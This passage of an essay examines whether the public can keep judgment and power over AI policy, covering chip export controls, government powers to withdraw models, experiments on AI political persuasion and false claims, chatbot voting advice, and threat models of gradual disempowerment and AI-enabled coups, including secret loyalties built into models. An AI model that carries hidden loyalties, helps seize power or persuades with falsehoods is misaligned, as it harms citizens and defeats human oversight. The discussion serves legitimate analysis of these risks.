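Enforcement is sometimes slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling. The New York Times reported that the agents continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies about a year later, on November 23, 2026. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, and Nvidia has begun to require some foreign data centres to verify where its chips are.

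In each case the chips were fairly easy to count. The trouble came from officials who left a gap in the rules, approved the sales or acted slowly. Voters can replace such officials, but few will hear of an export licence, so Hibbard's informed public would have to rely on journalists and congressional committees to monitor export licensing.

Export controls might also make a treaty harder to reach. They aim to keep China behind, whereas a limit on superintelligence would need China's consent. The more China builds its own chips in response, the less leverage the controls provide. Someone who expects no agreement will accept these drawbacks, but someone who thinks only an agreement can work may not.

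After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, with another exchange planned by November. A warning channel doesn't restrict either country, but Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline only weeks before the first treaty restricting nuclear tests, in 1963. An AI treaty would be harder to verify, because a nuclear test in the atmosphere can be detected from far away, while a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running permitted models. Inspectors would need to get inside the data centres, or the chips would need to record what they compute in a way that neither side could falsify.

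### When the government holds the switch

The powers that would stop a dangerous model would also let a president punish a company he dislikes. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that this is already a problem. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company, with little or no justification in the article's view. Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, said the administration would probably do so again to a company that doesn't "cooperate". The article warns that a president could pull a model because he finds it "too woke", and that the company would have little chance in court because the government doesn't have to publish its reasons.

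The public can't check the rules either. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the White House met the large AI companies in August to clear up confusion about how it regulates frontier models, but didn't publish the rules. The Civitas Institute argues that the president currently has no legal basis for vetting models before release, and that the emergency laws he might cite weren't written for that purpose. If that is right, companies that submit to vetting do so under a power that no legislature granted.

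In Pettit's terms, a government with such power dominates the companies. It could come to dominate the public too if everyone relies on models it can alter or withdraw. Rost cites a warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand.

Cato's article complains that no statute, fixed criteria or threshold binds the government, and that it has no duty to publish its reasons and faces no appeal. To fix this, Congress would define which dangers justify an order, officials would have to explain each order, and a court could overturn it. These safeguards are a better argument for a careful law than for no law, because the abuses Cato describes happened without one. The Kill Switch Act, whatever its other faults, at least lists its triggers and requires a proportionate response.

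The safeguards have drawbacks. A published explanation could reveal a weakness that criminals would use, so a judge might have to read some of it in private. Court hearings take time, though officials could act first and defend the order within days. Fixed criteria may not cover a danger nobody has foreseen, and vague ones would leave officials with the discretion that Cato wants to remove.

A government can also abuse its power by choosing not to enforce the rules. It might overlook violations by a company that donates to causes it favors, and WilmerHale expects Congress to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including gifts towards a new White House ballroom. Appeals courts don't correct this, because a company that benefits from lax enforcement won't appeal. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to give states full authority to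 enforce any federal AI rules. If Congress agrees, a president who wanted to protect a developer would also have to persuade the states not to enforce the rules.

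## Whether the public keeps its judgment and power as AI advances

Hibbard's sixth premise is that the public keeps its judgment and power as AI advances. By 2035, a public that won a good law in 2027 may have spent years asking AI systems about politics, and employers, tax offices and armies may need it less.

### How well AI persuades

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran around the 2024 presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a preference scale from 0 to 100, the conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, which Bailey and Torres (2025) put at roughly four times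 the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 on such a scale still votes for Trump, and only people near the middle change sides. But in Massachusetts, where the model argued about legalizing psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had a settled view. Most voters' opinions on the details of AI law are probably more like their opinions on psychedelics than on Trump.

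Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Giving the models personal information about the participants shifted opinions by less than half a point more on average, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

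Models were more persuasive when they supplied many facts. Those instructed only to be persuasive shifted opinion by 8.3 points, while those instructed to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Training for persuasion also helped. It made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of 2024, so a law that bound only the largest developers would leave out plenty of persuasive AI.

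*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants didn't know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
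| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | None | About 13 |

The best individual persuader, a coached debater, fell 4 points short of the AI's average. When the researchers made the AI match the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. In a separate test, the AI got people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group, while professional fundraisers got about 7 pence more.

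### Facts that aren't true

A public that changes its mind because it has heard more facts sounds like the one Hibbard wanted, but many of the facts the models gave were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, about 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but about 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive configurations, compared with 16% in the average one. Lying didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up did no better than one that wasn't. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 study and Lin's: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The models may make more errors because they run out of accurate facts when they have to produce dozens in a few minutes.

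Participants in the 2026 experiments couldn't tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. This casts doubt on any measure of an informed public that relies on people's own reports. It also means that accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and runs the model.

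The effects mostly faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on giving to charity was no longer detectable after less than five months. But many people now talk to chatbots every day, and these experiments can't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, increase it, or cancel out as people hear from different models.

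### What a quiet election can show

Despite AI's persuasiveness, AI-generated advertisements and covert foreign accounts do not seem to have swayed the 2026 US midterm elections. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) adds that more than 90% of this spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", but he won his Senate race in Michigan. Covert accounts linked to China drew attention mostly from one another. The Cato Institute concludes that AI disinformation disrupted neither the 2024 election nor the 2026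 election, and credits voters with being quite discerning.

That is decent evidence about crude fakes. A Texan programmer told KPBS that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details of the advertisements he had seen. It is much weaker evidence about conversations, which are what the experiments tested. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that only 8% of adults were using chatbots for that purpose. Suppose every one of them had a conversation that favoured the same party and shifted them by 3 points. Averaged over all adults, the shift would be

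0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points,

which nobody could have seen in a Democratic landslide. If half of adults used chatbots this way, it would be 1.5 points. Austria rejected its reactor with 50.47% of the vote.

A quiet election also doesn't show how people would have voted without the fakes, or rule out operations that no one has discovered. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust, because fakes let people dismiss real evidence as made up. If a developer's safety memo leaked a week before a vote on AI law, its executives could call the memo a fake, and most voters would have no way to check.

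### An adviser that belongs to a developer

In a Yale University experiment with about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate shortly before the midterms, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Once users had explained their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study didn't measure whether the advice was accurate or slanted.

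A Princeton team appears to have found the opposite. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that volunteers in five states asked ChatGPT the same questions through their own accounts. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in only 2 of 576 answers to people who said which issue they cared about most. The results probably differ because the Princeton questions were short and fixed, while the Yale users could explain themselves at length. This suggests that a safeguard may work for a single question but fail in a longer conversation.

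The Princeton team repeated the test about a week after the vote. The model now named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those favoured Democrats. The share of its answers to requests for voting advice that cited an official source of voting information fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards. This may be because people don't need a polling place once the polls have closed. Still, the advice changed within weeks, and users had no part in the change.

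The companies whose chatbots answer voters' questions about AI law are the ones that law would bind. On most other political subjects, a chatbot's owner has no more at stake than a newspaper's owner. Without lying, a developer could train its model to mention the costs of regulation a little more often than the benefits, and few users would notice. Neither of these studies tested for that, but researchers could easily do so with the Princeton method by asking about AI bills instead of Senate candidates. A regulator could require developers to allow such tests.

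### When AI runs the campaign for a new law

Ballot measures on data centres have been the public's most direct votes on AI so far. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026), a political scientist in Chile, argues that AI will change how such measures are made. He notes that citizens who propose a law must draft it well enough to survive a court challenge, collect perhaps hundreds of thousands of signatures, and then win the campaign. AI can write the draft in seconds, direct volunteers to the households most likely to support it, and create large numbers of fake supporters online. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden backers drafts a proposal for mass deportations and campaigns for it until it wins with 58% of the vote.

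He objects more to the loss of legitimacy than to the result. In his research, citizens' initiatives work as a safety valve that lets people force an issue without rioting, but only if unions, charities and other groups can answer the proposal in a public debate. When each voter hears a separate argument in private, there is no common debate, and the losers may reasonably wonder whether a machine decided the vote instead of their fellow citizens.

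Some of these claims are overstated. The experiments contradict Altman's claim that tailored messages are vastly more effective than broadcast ones. He also lists Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union and Chile's 2022 vote on its constitution among contests with "similar dynamics" to recent AI interference, though both took place before the release of ChatGPT. Cheap drafting helps poor campaigns as well as rich ones, since a few neighbours who want to limit a data centre can now get a competent first draft without hiring a lawyer.

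One of his remedies is a compulsory wait between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, so that opponents have time to answer. The wait would delay limits on AI too, and AI law is already slow. A delay of a few months still seems worthwhile, because a limit that half the country regards as the work of bots would be repealed after the next change of government.

### Help from the same machines

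AI models that can argue patiently with millions of people can also correct their mistakes. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a model that answered the evidence they found convincing. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. (In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.) Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people who questioned a chatbot about politics learned about as much as people who searched the internet.

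AI may also help people agree. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their views on a political question, and the model drafted a statement that it predicted they could all accept. It then revised the statement in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A mini-public could use such a tool to hear from far more people than could meet in person, provided someone other than the developer can check what the model leaves out.

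Chatbots still give unreliable advice on practical matters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 2026 tests of seven chatbots, about 14% of answers on how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three. Its developer, Anthropic, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a programming interface, but the researchers said the ordinary website gave similar results. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognize AI-made images, even ones they had generated.

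Voters seem to distinguish between using AI and being governed by it. *Synthetic political actors* compares candidates who offered to let an AI system make the decisions with candidates who used AI in other ways. AI Steve, a British candidate built around a chatbot, got 179 votes. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that grew out of an engineer's campaign for digital democracy, got 3.8 million votes and 11 lower house seats in 2026.

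The evidence on whether the public will keep its judgment as AI advances is fairly even. AI can mislead voters about as easily as it can teach them, and which it does depends on people who answer to shareholders, unless the law constrains them.

### Why governments need their citizens

Even a public with perfect judgment would need some power over the people who govern it. An election result takes effect only if clerks certify it, judges uphold it and soldiers refuse to help the loser stay in office. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to bargain with the people who could supply money and men for their wars, and that parliaments and rights grew partly out of those bargains. Britain dropped the property test for men's votes in 1918, during the First World War, in which many men without a vote had fought.

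Taxes still give people this kind of power over government. In 2024, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. A government with $5 trillion in revenue and the same mix would lose about $2.1 trillion if workers who account for half of those taxes stopped work for a year. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and individuals' share fell to 10%, the same strike would cost it $250 billion. A government that valued a policy at $1 trillion would drop the policy to end the first strike but not the second. Once AI companies paid most of the taxes, it would also give more weight to what they wanted.

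In 2005, Hibbard warned that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers, and hoped this would force a public debate. Since 2025, other writers have extended the argument to nearly everything citizens do.

### How people could lose their hold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI system rebels and no one plans a takeover.

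1. The economy, the culture and the state serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, create and staff offices.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Companies and countries that keep people in the roles will lose to rivals that don't, so few can afford to refuse.
4. As institutions stop needing people, they drift away from what people want. Each also pulls the others along, for instance when automated companies lobby the state for laws that suit them.
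5. By the time people object, they no longer have the means to reverse it.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because countries do forbid profitable practices, such as child labour, and stay rich. The argument depends most on the fourth. An institution that no longer needs people might still serve them because the law requires it, or because its AI systems do what voters ask. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that somebody has to protect the law and the systems from constant pressure to weaken them, and that this pressure comes from whoever has the money.

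*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that powerful people pay for schools, roads and hospitals largely because healthy, educated workers make them richer, and that this reason disappears if AI does the work. The paper draws on the resource curse, in which a government funded by oil neglects its people because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first, removing the positions from which people rise. Their remedies include building AI that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them, and spreading ownership of AI more widely.

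*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is about deliberate seizures of power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to help. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, lawmakers voted it down within hours. The court that later removed him credited citizens who resisted and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a leader could replace such soldiers with AI systems loyal to him. An insider at an AI developer could also build a secret loyalty into models that the government later buys, or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup.

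A coup could come sooner than gradual disempowerment or the intelligence curse, which both require AI to replace most workers. For a coup, AI would need to replace only the people who could otherwise stop it by refusing to cooperate, and that could happen while nearly everyone else still has a job.

### Testing the argument on people nobody needs

Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries since it found large oil fields in 1969. Botswana has depended largely on diamonds since soon after its independence in 1966, and its voters removed the governing party in 2024. Researchers who compare many countries disagree about whether resource wealth harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not lead to dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil has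 hindered democracy since about 1980, after governments had taken over the revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the government receives the revenue.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive an oil windfall that comes after its institutions are in place. But Norway still needed people to teach classes and guard parliament, so its experience doesn't tell us whether a democracy can survive when it no longer needs its people.

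Pensioners are a better test, since most of them no longer work. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with roughly half of those under 25, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. So people can have power through votes alone, although pensioners also have the support of workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Hibbard cites a proposal by the roboticist Hans Moravec to lower the retirement age gradually to birth, so that everyone would draw a pension from the wealth machines produce. Then no working majority would support the pensioners, and a strike would be pointless if the machines' owners stopped paying.

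The end of conscription gives some reason to think that citizens can keep their political power when the state needs them less. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and most of Western Europe followed after the Cold War. No country took away the vote because it no longer needed to draft young men. Institutions often outlast the bargain that created them, since people grow up with them, judges enforce them, and politicians who attack them risk their careers. But a volunteer army still consists of citizens, so this is also only a partial test of what AI could change.

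Being needed doesn't by itself give people power. Slaves did much of the work in the American South, and migrants make up over nine tenths of Qatar's workforce but cannot vote. Work gives people leverage only when they can safely refuse to do it, and that depends on laws and organizations. This counts against the simplest form of the argument, that political power follows economic usefulness. It also suggests that people could keep some power after their usefulness declines, if the laws and organizations are strong enough.

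### Machines that refuse

The public cannot rely on soldiers and police to refuse orders to use force against it. In October 1989 security forces in Leipzig let a huge demonstration pass, but four months earlier Chinese soldiers had fired on crowds in Beijing. A military AI system that always refused unlawful orders would be a better check than a conscript with a family to support. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules requiring such refusal, inspections of AI systems for secret loyalties, and wider access to the most capable models so that no small group has sole access.

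Somebody would still have to decide which orders are unlawful and verify that the system refuses them, which raises the same difficulties as inspecting a model's motives. It would also matter who could retrain the system before a coup. This is already a political question. Cato says that surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons were central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and it thinks both parties might agree on guardrails for these uses.

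AI could make a country so rich that keeping everyone comfortable would cost its rulers almost nothing. That would prevent a great deal of misery, but people who lived well only because the owners of the machines chose to be generous would be like Pettit's slaves with a kind master. Widely shared ownership would be safer than relying on generosity, as long as courts still protected the property of people who had no other power.

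### Acting while people are still needed

If the argument is even partly right, limits on AI are easier to win now than they will be later. Norway's experience suggests that institutions hold up best when they are in place before the money arrives. A tax on AI companies can still wait until they earn the income, provided voters still control the legislature by then. Rules on who commands military AI are more urgent, because the people they would restrain might later be able to block them.

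Employment data so far show little sign that people have lost their economic power. In August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady. Rising interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain some of the drop, though the researchers tried to adjust for such factors. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records up to 2024 and found almost no effect on workers' pay or hours. Both studies cover periods when AI models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

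The American pattern would fit Drago and Laine's prediction that automation starts with junior jobs, but it would also fit an ordinary downturn in graduate hiring. Job counts also don't measure workers' leverage directly. A worker whose employer could replace her with AI next month still counts as employed, but threatening to strike gives her little leverage. The share of national income that goes to wages might show this loss of leverage earlier, but in the United States that share had been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots. A coup would require replacing so few people with AI that the unemployment rate might not change beforehand.
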